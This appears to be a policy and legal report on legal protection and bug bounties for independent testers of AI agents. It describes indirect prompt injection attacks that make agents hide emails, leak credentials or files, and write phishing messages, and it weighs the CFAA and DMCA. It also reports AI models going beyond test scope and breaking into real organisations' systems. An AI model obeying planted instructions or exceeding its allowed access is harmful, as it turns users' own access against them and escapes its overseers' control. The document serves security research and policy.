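# Legal Protection and Bounties for Independent Testing of AI Agents

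## How AI agents are hijacked and why outsiders test them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as browsing the web, sending email or running code, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text for a person to read. An agent that sorts an inbox, for example, opens the messages, files some, answers others and reports back. To do this, it needs access to the user's accounts and has to read a lot of material written by strangers.

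Because of that combination, anyone who can put text where the agent will read it (a web page, an email, a shared file) may be able to make the agent follow that text instead of its user. This is called agent hijacking. The usual method is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads while doing a task, without having to address the agent directly.

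Much of what the public knows about these attacks comes from independent testers, who probe deployed systems without being employed or hired by the companies that make them. Laws on computer intrusion and copyright can apply to their work, companies can sue them or close their accounts, and a careless test can hurt uninvolved people. Governments and companies can improve this situation mainly by promising testers legal protection on certain conditions and by paying for valid reports, usually through a standing offer called a bug bounty.

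### A hijack from start to finish

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario in which a user asks her AI agent to check for urgent emails. The agent calls its mail tool and gets back several messages. One concerns a contract with a deadline. Another looks like marketing, but an attacker wrote it, and its body contains a passage telling the agent to mark the deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary.

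The model receives all of this as a single text, along with the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, and generates its next action from that text. If the attack works, the model calls the mail tool to mark the deadline email as read. The agent then writes a summary of everything else, and the user misses her deadline with no reason to suspect the assistant. Most agent products show a log of the agent's actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

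The attacker in this story didn't need a password because the agent did the harm with the user's own access. To the mail server, it looked like any other action she had delegated. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim either. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report published with the model) that one email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarizes it, provided the attack succeeds.

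*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that current agents generally combine trusted instructions from the developer with untrusted data in a single input. This leaves them open to hijacking. Database programmers faced the same problem earlier, when attackers typed commands into web forms, and dealt with it by sending commands and data separately. A language model doesn't separate the two by itself, because it receives both as language. Developers train models to ignore planted instructions and put filters around them, which helps but doesn't remove the cause.

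A hijacked agent can cause worse harm than a missed deadline. In CAISI's tests, planted text frequently got an agent to download and run a program from an untrusted address, to send a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient, or to write personalized phishing emails to everyone the user had a meeting with.

### Why this is not an ordinary bug

For AI agents, a flaw is best defined broadly, as any condition or behavior of a system that lets someone violate its safety or security policy. This includes ordinary software bugs. Most of those produce the same failure whenever they get the same input, so an engineer can reproduce the failure, find the faulty line and release a patch. Hijacking flaws are much harder to reproduce, locate and patch.

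A hijacking attack works only some of the time. CAISI ran five malicious tasks against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt at each task, and 80% with 25 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had already succeeded, and many failed even against the model they had worked on before, though on the Claude and GPT models half or more worked a second time. A single attempt is therefore weak evidence, whether it is a company's failure to reproduce a tester's attack or a tester's screenshot of one success.

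Fixes are also less final, because there is no faulty line of code to change. The remedy is usually more training or another filter, which may cover only the attacks the developer had in mind. CAISI tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks far better than its predecessor; the strongest of these attacks succeeded against it 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for that model. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time, on tasks the attack writers had not used to develop it.

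Protection can also fail to carry over from one kind of work to another. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tried handwritten attacks in a web browser against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none of 140 multi-step attempts succeeded. When the same models worked as coding agents, attacks planted in "skills" (add-on packages of instructions that an agent loads) succeeded up to 100% of the time. Saban thinks developers hardened the browser because attackers target it so heavily. Training on more attacks does not always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported on research in which it left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same one over and over.

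Hijacking attacks can work across products that share no code, whereas an ordinary bug usually belongs to one product or one shared component. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their study, and found that they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. But no attack that had beaten Alibaba's much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One template, which presents the whole exchange as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Anyone who reports such an attack to one company therefore also has information about its competitors' products.

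And then there is the question of whose flaw it is. Up to five parties may be involved:

- the **model maker**, which trained the model;
- the **deployer**, which built the product around it and chose its tools and permissions;
- the **user**, who sets the task and lends the agent access;
- the **owner of the page** (or mailbox, or file store) that carries the planted text;
- the **owner of the system acted on**, such as a bank whose website the agent operates.

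One company often fills several of these roles. Each of the five can take some, but not all, of the possible steps against the flaw. The maker can retrain the model, the deployer can narrow the agent's permissions, the page owner can delete the text, the bank can ask for confirmation before a transfer, and the user can withhold access. Tests of agents can easily affect third parties, meaning anyone other than the tester and the company whose agent she tests.

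### How often attackers succeed

The answer depends heavily on the attacker. Contests with prize money have produced the largest data sets. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and obtained more than 62,000 policy violations. Indirect injections had a success rate of 27.1%, against 5.7% for attacks typed straight to the agent. (Those rates do not come from dividing all successes by all attempts, which would give about 3.4%.)

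The contest that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed drew 464 people, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks were harder because, in nearly all scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no hint of the attack. But contestants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn with the agent.

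Some newer models do much better against known attacks. Gray Swan, the security company that ran that contest, keeps a benchmark of 1,804 contest attacks, selected because they worked across models. According to Anthropic's system card, an attacker using these has a 0.1% chance of hijacking Claude Fable 5.1 in one attempt and a 1.0% chance within 15. The chance within 15 attempts was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from any other developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose to publish this comparison about its own product, and it is unclear whether the rival models had extra safeguards switched on.

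Fixed sets of attacks flatter a model, as Anthropic itself warns. Its system card also gives results for Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves by trial and error, and for a set of browser attacks that testers first developed against an older Claude model. These are the figures for Fable 5.1, with and without the safeguards that Anthropic adds against injection:

| Setting and attacker | Attempts that succeeded, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once | Attempts that succeeded, with safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once |
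|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade (200 attempts per scenario) | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade (200 attempts) | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Desktop control, Shade (200 attempts) | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser, attacks from an older model (10 attempts) | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The 57% figure comes from a test in which Gray Swan had trained the stronger attacker on the same 40 scenarios that it then attacked, which Anthropic calls a highly permissive test. When a filter for cybersecurity misuse fires, the product passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack in that test came through the older model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those led to a hijack. Users are still exposed to the weakness, because they use the whole product. This is a decent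 argument for testing products as people use them, since a test of the new model alone would have missed the problem.

Results from other studies vary widely. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports average compromise rates above 90% for attacks that adapt to the agent and reach it through what it sees on a page, while Saban's browser attacks never worked. Both results can be right. Saban argues that the high rates in the literature come largely from machine-optimized attack text, and his own templates were handwritten. Rates also depend on what counts as a hijack. In WASP, a benchmark for web agents that *AgentDrift* (2026) summarizes, planted text diverted agents from their task in 17% to 86% of cases, but they completed the attacker's full goal in at most 16%. Whether diversion alone counts as a hijack is partly a matter of choice, and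 any scheme that pays for hijacks has to decide.

In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The best models have improved a great deal since, but his statement still seems right if "secure" means that a skilled and patient attacker fails. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor, contains successful attacks on every provider's leading models, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Even if the success rate in real inboxes were only 0.1% per attempt, an email to a thousand agents would hijack one of them on average, and the attacker could send another the next day.

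### What outsiders find

In October 2026, researchers at the security company Zenity disclosed a chain of flaws in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform on which businesses run their own agents. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) reports that the researchers injected instructions into one publicly accessible agent that had a web tool. The instructions sent the tool to an internal address where cloud machines get their temporary credentials, and the agent returned those credentials. By default, the platform gave each agent's credentials permission to read, change and delete every other agent in the same customer account and region. The researchers could therefore use one agent to access private conversations, stored passwords and program code, and to alter other agents' long-term memory so that the hijack would persist.

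The attack began with a prompt injection that compromised one agent. A permissions mistake familiar to cloud engineers then exposed all the others. Even thorough testing of the underlying model would not have revealed that mistake.

There have been other such finds. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a flaw in OpenAI's tool for building workplace agents that an attacker could have exploited with a single phishing link. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July. The targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

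Outsiders find things that companies' own testers miss partly because they are more numerous and varied. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that public contests show what dedicated human attackers can do to models that already withstand the standard tests. In the contest data, successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, so several hundred people working for weeks did not come close to finding them all. Individual talent also mattered a lot, and a company can't know in advance who the right people to hire are. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across models and scenarios with little change, and in four of the five, every attack came from a single contestant.

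Outsiders also publish test results that developers do not. VentureBeat compared what three developers disclose about prompt injection and found that only one gave success rates for repeated attempts, or results with safeguards on and off. Promptfoo, an outside firm, showed that the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its own rules) against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over several turns of conversation; OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figure. This evidence is not a controlled comparison between in-house and outside testers, and companies presumably catch many flaws that the public never hears about. Still, outsiders found the flaws described here in models and products that developers had already released.

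Criminals are also developing tools for indirect prompt injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). Scaring off honest testers would not remove the flaws these attacks exploit.

But honest testers can do damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of a UK government test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability, the model went beyond the test's scope and affected real people and organizations. Specialists ran that official evaluation, and it involved no hijacking. An amateur who plants instructions on a busy website has less control over what follows. The policy question is how to get outsiders to look for these flaws and report them, without fear of prosecution, lawsuits or bans, while protecting everyone else from harm caused by their experiments.

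### Six test cases

Testing an agent can range from working alone on one's own laptop to laying a trap on a public website. The six cases below cover most of that range. In each, the tester wants to find a flaw and report it, and no company has hired her or given her special permission.

1. **Her own agent, her own page.** The tester puts up a web page with hidden instructions, points her own agent at it and watches whether the agent sends a file to an address that she controls. The file contains dummy data. She keeps the page away from search engines and deletes it afterwards.

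2. **The colleague who agreed.** She emails hidden instructions to a friend at another company, who has agreed to let his work assistant read the message. The assistant runs on his employer's account and can open the employer's files. Nobody has asked the employer.

3. **The public forum.** She posts a comment with hidden instructions on a forum that someone else owns, to see whether agents that browse it will follow them. The instructions ask only for something harmless, such as a visit to a page where she counts the arrivals. She can't tell whose agents will read the comment, and neither the forum's owner nor the agents' users know about the test.

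4. **The shop or the bank.** She hijacks her own agent with her own page, as in case 1, but this time the agent is logged in to her account at an online shop or a bank. The planted text makes it place an order or move money between two accounts in her name. The login and the money are hers. The computers that carry out the action belong to the shop or the bank, which knows nothing of the experiment.

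5. **The second account.** The company that runs the agent notices attack text in her sessions and bans her. She believes that she is close to a serious flaw, so she opens a new account with a different email address and carries on.

6. **The locked program.** She installs an agent on her own computer. Its maker has encrypted parts of the program, including the code that decides which actions need the user's approval. She decrypts those parts to look for a way around the approval step, and does not share the decrypted code with anyone.

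## Unauthorized access: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act after Van Buren

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1984 is the main US federal law against computer intrusion, and it covers practically every machine connected to the internet. Testers of AI agents could face criminal charges or lawsuits from companies under it. Most disputes over the act concern what it means to enter a computer without permission. Agent hijacking complicates this question because the agent normally has permission to be where it is, and the person who wrote the hidden instructions may never log in to anything.

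### What the statute forbids

Four offenses in the act are relevant to agent testing. The table follows the text of *18 U.S.C. § 1030* and gives the maximum prison term for a first offense.

| Offense | What a prosecutor has to prove | Access needed? | Longest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access, (a)(2) | She intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or exceeded authorized access, and obtained information | Yes | 1 year; 5 in aggravated cases |
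| Intentional damage, (a)(5)(A) | She knowingly sent a program, information, code or command, and by doing so intentionally caused damage without authorization | No | 1 year; 10 if the harm is serious; more if someone is badly hurt or killed |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | She intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and recklessly caused damage | Yes | 1 year; 5 if the harm is serious |
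| Other damage, (a)(5)(C) | She intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and caused damage and loss, whether or not she foresaw them | Yes | 1 year |

An access offense is aggravated if the person acted for private financial gain, meant to further another crime or tort, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. The private gain provision could be read to cover a tester who hopes for a bounty. Serious harm includes $5,000 of losses within a year or damage to ten or more computers, and a hijack on a busy web page could reach that number in an afternoon. Failed attempts are also crimes. The act exempts authorized police and intelligence work but not research.

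The act does not define "without authorization", but it defines "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to get or change information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information. The act uses a separate term, "loss", for monetary costs.

Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can also sue within two years, provided the case involves one of five kinds of harm. The usual one is a loss of at least $5,000 in a year. The others are interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to certain government computers. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an incident and assessing the damage, so a company that has a few engineers investigate for a week can pass $5,000 even if the tester broke nothing,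 though it must still prove a violation. The act bars suits over negligent software design, so users can't use it to sue the maker of an agent that is easy to hijack.

### Van Buren and the closed gate

Nathan Van Buren was a police sergeant in Georgia with a valid login to a law enforcement database. A local man he had been warned to avoid asked him to look up a license plate to find out whether its owner was an undercover officer. The plate was fictitious and the man was working with the police. Department policy allowed searches only for police work, and a jury convicted Van Buren of exceeding his authorized access by running the search.

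In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Van Buren. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the central dispute was over the word "so" in "entitled so to obtain". The government took it to mean "in that particular manner or circumstance", which would have made any limit in a policy or contract a limit on access. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, took it to refer only to the method of obtaining information, which is through a computer the person is allowed to use. An employee who is allowed to open Folder Y doesn't violate the act by opening it for a bad reason, but he may violate it by getting into Folder X if he has no access to that folder. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry".

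Justice Thomas, joined in dissent by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Alito, thought that whether someone is entitled to obtain information always depends on the circumstances. He compared computers with land, where someone who is let in for one purpose and uses the entry for another is a trespasser. Had that view won, most testers of AI products would risk violating the Act, because companies give people accounts to use the product, not to attack it.

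In footnote 8 of Van Buren, the majority declined to decide whether only technological ("code-based") barriers close a gate, or whether limits in contracts and policies do too. The Congressional Research Service offers three possible readings. First, a contract might be able to close off an area entirely but not restrict the reasons for entering it, so a rule against opening the "games" folder could count, but a rule against playing games at work could not. Second, the test might be mainly technological, with written rules helping to show what a barrier means, as when a company shares a password and says who may use it. Third, the Court may have wanted to leave room for earlier decisions in which a company withdrew permission by letter.

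Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, prefers a test based on authentication, such as a password check, and cites footnote 9 of the opinion in support. He distinguishes real barriers from mere "speed bumps", and concedes that the line between them depends partly on social expectations. Ohm, in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, expects courts to treat gates as solid and visible, so a clause buried in a site's terms of service would not count. He adds that nearly every terms-of-service case so far has concerned how or why someone used a site, which is the kind of limit the Court rejected.

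They differ over personal letters. Ohm sees no reason for the law to respect a password but ignore a clear written demand to stay out. He admits that this is a minority view among scholars of the act. But it isn't eccentric, and a tester who has received such a letter would be unwise to rely on the majority view.

### Breaking the terms, and carrying on after a warning

The lower-court case closest to a tester's position is *Sandvig v. Barr*, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided in 2020, a year before *Van Buren*. Academic researchers planned to test employment websites for race and gender discrimination by giving them false information, which the terms of service forbade. They sued before anyone had charged them, arguing that the threat of prosecution chilled their speech. The judge avoided the constitutional question by reading the CFAA narrowly and concluding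 that violating a consumer website's terms of service is not in itself a crime. A trial judge's reading doesn't bind other courts, but *Van Buren* has made this one much easier to defend. It helps a tester whose only violation was lying on a sign-up form or sending prompts that the terms prohibit.

Access can become unauthorized once a company tells a tester to stop. Power Ventures ran a service that let people manage several social networks in one place, and its users gave it permission to enter their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Power Ventures continued, and in 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held it liable. The users' permission was not enough once Facebook had expressly withdrawn its own. The same reasoning could apply to a tester who works through a friend's account.

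hiQ Labs, a data company, copied public profiles from LinkedIn. LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter and put up technical blocks. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit to reconsider in light of Van Buren, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit again sided with hiQ on the CFAA, reasoning that viewing pages open to everyone does not require authorization. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

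In the western states, at least, a company can revoke by letter someone's permission to use a system behind a login, but probably not to view a public web page. AI agents are nearly always behind a login. A tester who defeats a CFAA claim may still face a contract claim.

### Who accesses what when an agent acts

These cases all involve a person or company entering a system. With an AI agent, at least three parties might be responsible for what it does: the user who set the task, the company that runs the agent, and, if the agent was hijacked, whoever wrote the planted text.

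*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the first federal appeals ruling on the point. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to click. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

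In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems, although the appeals court put her order on hold. She relied on the Power Ventures case, and Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of a violation. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says that although customers had let the assistant into their accounts, this was not enough because Amazon had not authorized the assistant.

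On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The panel found that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. It also found that Perplexity did not use the assistant as a tool to gain access, because the user is the one who accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help, as Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains. The assistant itself could not violate the act, because the act applies to persons and the assistant, "however advanced", is a tool. The judges added that the act is a criminal statute whose ambiguities favor the defendant, and that Amazon's theory might have made Amazon's own customers criminals.

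The panel limited its holding to "access" under the CFAA and to the facts before it, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the result but observed that the Power Ventures decision still stands. In a comment on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman asked what the ruling means for Perplexity's users if Perplexity itself is not liable.

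Amazon asked the court to reconsider and lost again on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later it filed an amended complaint. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that the new complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. The ruling depended heavily on which computer communicated with which, so a change in the facts could matter a great deal. Many agents run in a remote browser on the AI company's machines, and the panel did not say who "accesses" a shop in that arrangement.

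### Is planting text a form of access?

The court held that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's store when its servers sent instructions to software on a user's computer and that software acted on them inside the store. A tester who plants text for an agent to read also sends instructions to software that acts on them elsewhere. Her case seems at first even stronger than Perplexity's, because she isn't in continuous contact with the agent and may not know it exists.

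Comet's customers had asked the assistant to shop, so the court could treat each purchase as the customer's own act. The analogy fails for a hijacked agent because the victim never asked it to mail out her files. She can hardly be the person who "intentionally" accessed them, so either the author of the planted text did or nobody did. A court reluctant to accept that nobody did could find that the attacker used the agent as a tool for getting in, much as an intruder uses malware. The Perplexity panel rejected a similar theory, but only for an assistant that was doing what its user wanted.

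Under an argument in JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, these cases would depend on whose task the access serves. An agent carrying out the user's task would borrow the user's authorization. Extending this reasoning suggests that a hijacked agent loses that authorization when it turns to the attacker's task, even though the login, machine and session are unchanged. I think this is the most natural account of what goes wrong in a hijack, but no court has adopted it in a hijacking case.

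Even before Van Buren, *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) described a "complex and confusing legal landscape" for people who attack machine learning systems. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024) examined different types of prompt injection separately under the act. This is the right approach because a person who types a trick prompt into her own chat session is using a product through an open gate, whatever the model then says, while a person who hides instructions in an email is trying to affect someone else's session.

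Ido Kilovaty, in Lawfare, argues that manipulating an AI system can be a computer crime, though he allows that some of it may be protected speech or acceptable security research. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* contends that indirect prompt injection falls into a gap in cybercrime law. The disagreement is partly about what "access" means. Planting text usually counts as access if causing software to fetch something is enough, but usually doesn't if the person must get into the machine themselves.

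### Damage without access

The intentional damage offense avoids this puzzle because it has no access element. The prosecutor has to show that the tester knowingly caused the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and intended the resulting damage. Ordinary English sentences are information, so if the tester plants text instructing an agent to delete a backup folder, and the agent deletes it, the facts fit the elements well.

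The damage provisions fit less well when the agent only leaks something. Copying a file to a stranger leaves the original intact and available, and the definition of damage covers integrity and availability but not secrecy. Prosecuting data theft, which many hijacking tests try to demonstrate, therefore seems to require the access offense. If planting text is not access, a leak might fall under neither offense, and criminals could exploit that gap as easily as researchers.

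A prosecutor might argue that a hijack damages the agent itself, because a program that was working for its user now works for someone else, which impairs its integrity. On this theory every successful hijack is damage, even one that only sends an agent to a harmless page. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), written when the typical attack was a doctored image, makes a related argument. It suggests that prosecutors could treat such an image as transmitted code that caused damage, with the damage being the money a bank lost as a result. That version is weak because the statute counts lost money as "loss". The argument about the agent's integrity is better, though it stretches the word "damage", which most people would apply to corrupted files and crashed servers.

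The intent requirement gives testers some protection, because carelessness is not enough for this offense. A tester who wants to count visits doesn't intend to delete anything. But if a court accepts that diverting the agent is the damage, she did intend it, and her good motives are no defense under the statute's text.

### The statute applied to the test cases

**Her own agent, her own page (case 1).** The law is close to settled in her favor, because she has an account, the file is a dummy and nobody else's data is involved. The company's terms may forbid attacks on its safeguards, but that is a limit on how she uses the product. The legal risk begins if the hijack returns more than she expected, such as credentials like those the Amazon Bedrock agent revealed. If they open somebody else's account, using them to look around would match the Folder X example exactly.

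**The colleague who agreed (case 2).** Whether this test violates the act is unsettled and depends on who counts as accessing the files. If it is the colleague, using the assistant as his tool, he is opening files his employer allows him to open. Under Van Buren, an employee who does that for a bad purpose doesn't violate the act, even if he means to sell the files to a competitor, though trade secret law may still apply. If it is the tester, she has no permission from the employer, and the Power Ventures case suggests that a user's consent can't always replace the owner's. Her position is better than Power Ventures's, since the employer has not told her to stop. Using only a dummy file made for the test would remove most of the risk. If the test alters real files, the act's damage offense also comes into play.

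**The public forum (case 3).** Posting the comment is probably lawful under the CFAA, because the forum lets people post and a rule against hidden instructions is a term of service. The effect on strangers' agents is a separate legal question, and their owners have not agreed to the test. Each agent that reaches her counting page gives her a little information, which is enough for the access offense's requirement of "information from any protected computer". It is unresolved whether planting text that diverts an agent counts as accessing the computer it runs on. If diverting an agent counts as damage, diverting ten agents on ten computers is enough for the ten-year maximum sentence. I would not expect a prosecutor to bring this case over a page counter, but a cautious lawyer could not tell her that the test is safe.

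**The shop or the bank (case 4).** She is probably not liable for unauthorized access. She uses her own account and valid login, and on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning she is the one who accesses the shop. Moving her own money between her own accounts damages nothing. Her position is less certain if the shop has said that it doesn't want agents. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent. Constantin reported that customers who sent Muse to the store saw a popup saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions of use. A tester who finds a way past the block has received a visible, specific warning. Ohm's reasoning about letters might extend to that warning. Kerr would probably ask whether the block is a real barrier or a speed bump.

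The second account (case 5) carries a serious risk under the access offense, though the question is still open. The company has shut her first account and presumably told her so, which looks like both a technological gate and a personal notice. Power Ventures lost on similar facts. In her favor, anyone can sign up, her new password is genuine, and the Van Buren majority was plainly unhappy with a reading that would "criminalize" using a pseudonym on Facebook. But that remark concerned people whom Facebook had not banned. In the Ninth Circuit, I expect a company would have a good chance of getting past the first stage of a lawsuit, and the fairness of the ban would make little difference.

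The locked program in case 6 mostly raises a copyright question, because she runs it on her own computer.

### How much exposure remains

Optimists think Van Buren already gives researchers most of the protection they need from the CFAA. Project DISCO, a technology industry policy blog, read the decision as clarifying that security research "should not be threatened with CFAA liability". On its account, footnote 8 mainly concerns insiders such as employees, who agree to their employer's rules, while outsiders face liability only if they bypass a technological barrier. Ohm likewise told researchers and journalists that they should feel more confident about breaking website restrictions.

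That is persuasive for the first case and mostly for the fourth, but less reassuring for agent testing in general. AI testers sign up and accept terms, and the company can cancel their accounts, so they are not quite the outsiders Project DISCO had in mind. The optimists were also writing about people who collect information from websites. The damage offense hardly arises when someone reads public pages, but it does arise when a tester sends instructions to a machine that can delete files.

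State law adds to the legal risk, because every state has its own computer crime statute and a narrow reading of the federal act doesn't automatically apply to it. California's equivalent, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, defines access more broadly. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit treated the state claim as succeeding or failing with the federal one, but Wilson Sonsini quotes the court as asking who was "accessing or causing the access". Someone whose hidden text makes another person's agent open a file fits "causing the access" fairly well. But an earlier California ruling cited in JOLT Digest held that taking data by a forbidden method is not a violation if the person was allowed to take the data. That ruling helps in the first and fourth cases, but not when a tester reaches other people's files.

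Fraud laws are a further risk. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that researchers who probe the limits of generative models may have to feed them false information. The federal wire fraud statute requires a scheme to deprive someone of money or property by deceit, so using a fake persona in a test prompt should not qualify, but it might if the persona gets an agent to issue a refund, particularly if the tester keeps the money.

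### Prosecutions, lawsuits and threats

No reliable count exists of how often any of this happens to people testing in good faith, and the known court cases under the CFAA mostly involve other parties. Power Ventures, hiQ and Perplexity were businesses in dispute with a larger platform. Van Buren was a police officer who took money for a favor. The *Sandvig* researchers had not been charged when they sued. The best-known prosecution for breaking terms of service, *United States v. Drew*, concerned a fake MySpace profile used to torment a teenage girl, and the judge set aside the conviction in 2009.

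An older case is more worrying for the tester on the public forum. In 1988 Robert Morris released a program that spread much further than he had planned and disabled parts of the early internet. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that this was an accident, and that a court still convicted Morris under the CFAA. Text that one agent reads and passes on to others could also spread further than its author intended.

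In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). Anthropic then reported that its models had entered the production systems of three organizations. Techdirt found a general consensus that CFAA violations were unlikely, partly because the act requires intentional access and no person had decided to break in. It also relayed a suggestion that prosecutors might have been more eager to bring charges if the models had come from a Chinese company. An independent tester who writes a hijack by hand would find it harder to deny intent than a laboratory whose model improvised one, even if she does far less harm.

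Threats are harder to trace than court cases, because a lawyer's letter that works leaves no public record. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that advises programmers and researchers, writes that CFAA risk is "a frequent topic of conversation" with its clients, and mentions in particular developers who build tools for accessing other people's websites. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar begin their paper with the 23 AI experts who in March 2024 called for legal protection for good-faith testing, citing uncertainty about how the act applies to products like ChatGPT. These reports of worry come from people who want the law changed, and they don't show how many tests never took place.

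Some threats do become public. In October 2021 the governor of Missouri called for the prosecution of a *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* reporter who had found teachers' Social Security numbers in the source code of a public page on a state website. The newspaper had warned the state and held its story until the page was down. The reporter did not know whether he would face a criminal case until four months later, when the county prosecutor announced that he would not bring charges.

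## Circumvention: copyright law and the three-yearly exemptions

A tester who owns her computer and has paid for the software on it can still break federal law by unlocking that software. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids bypassing the technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. Congress was mainly worried about piracy of films and music, but computer programs are copyrighted works too, so the section also applies to people who take software apart to look for flaws.

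A company injured by a violation can sue and ask for $200 to $2,500 per act instead of proving its losses. Violating the section willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offense. As under the CFAA, a tester who hopes for a bounty has reason to worry about the words "private financial gain".

### What counts as a lock

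Most disputes depend on two statutory definitions, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sets out. To circumvent is to descramble or decrypt a work, or otherwise to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the technological measure that locks it, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure "effectively controls access" to a work if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a person to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to gain access, and the standard example is a password prompt.

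A lock can "effectively" control access under the law even if it is weak. In 2000 a federal court in New York treated the encryption on DVDs as effective, although a Norwegian teenager had helped to break it and the program for doing so was widely available online.

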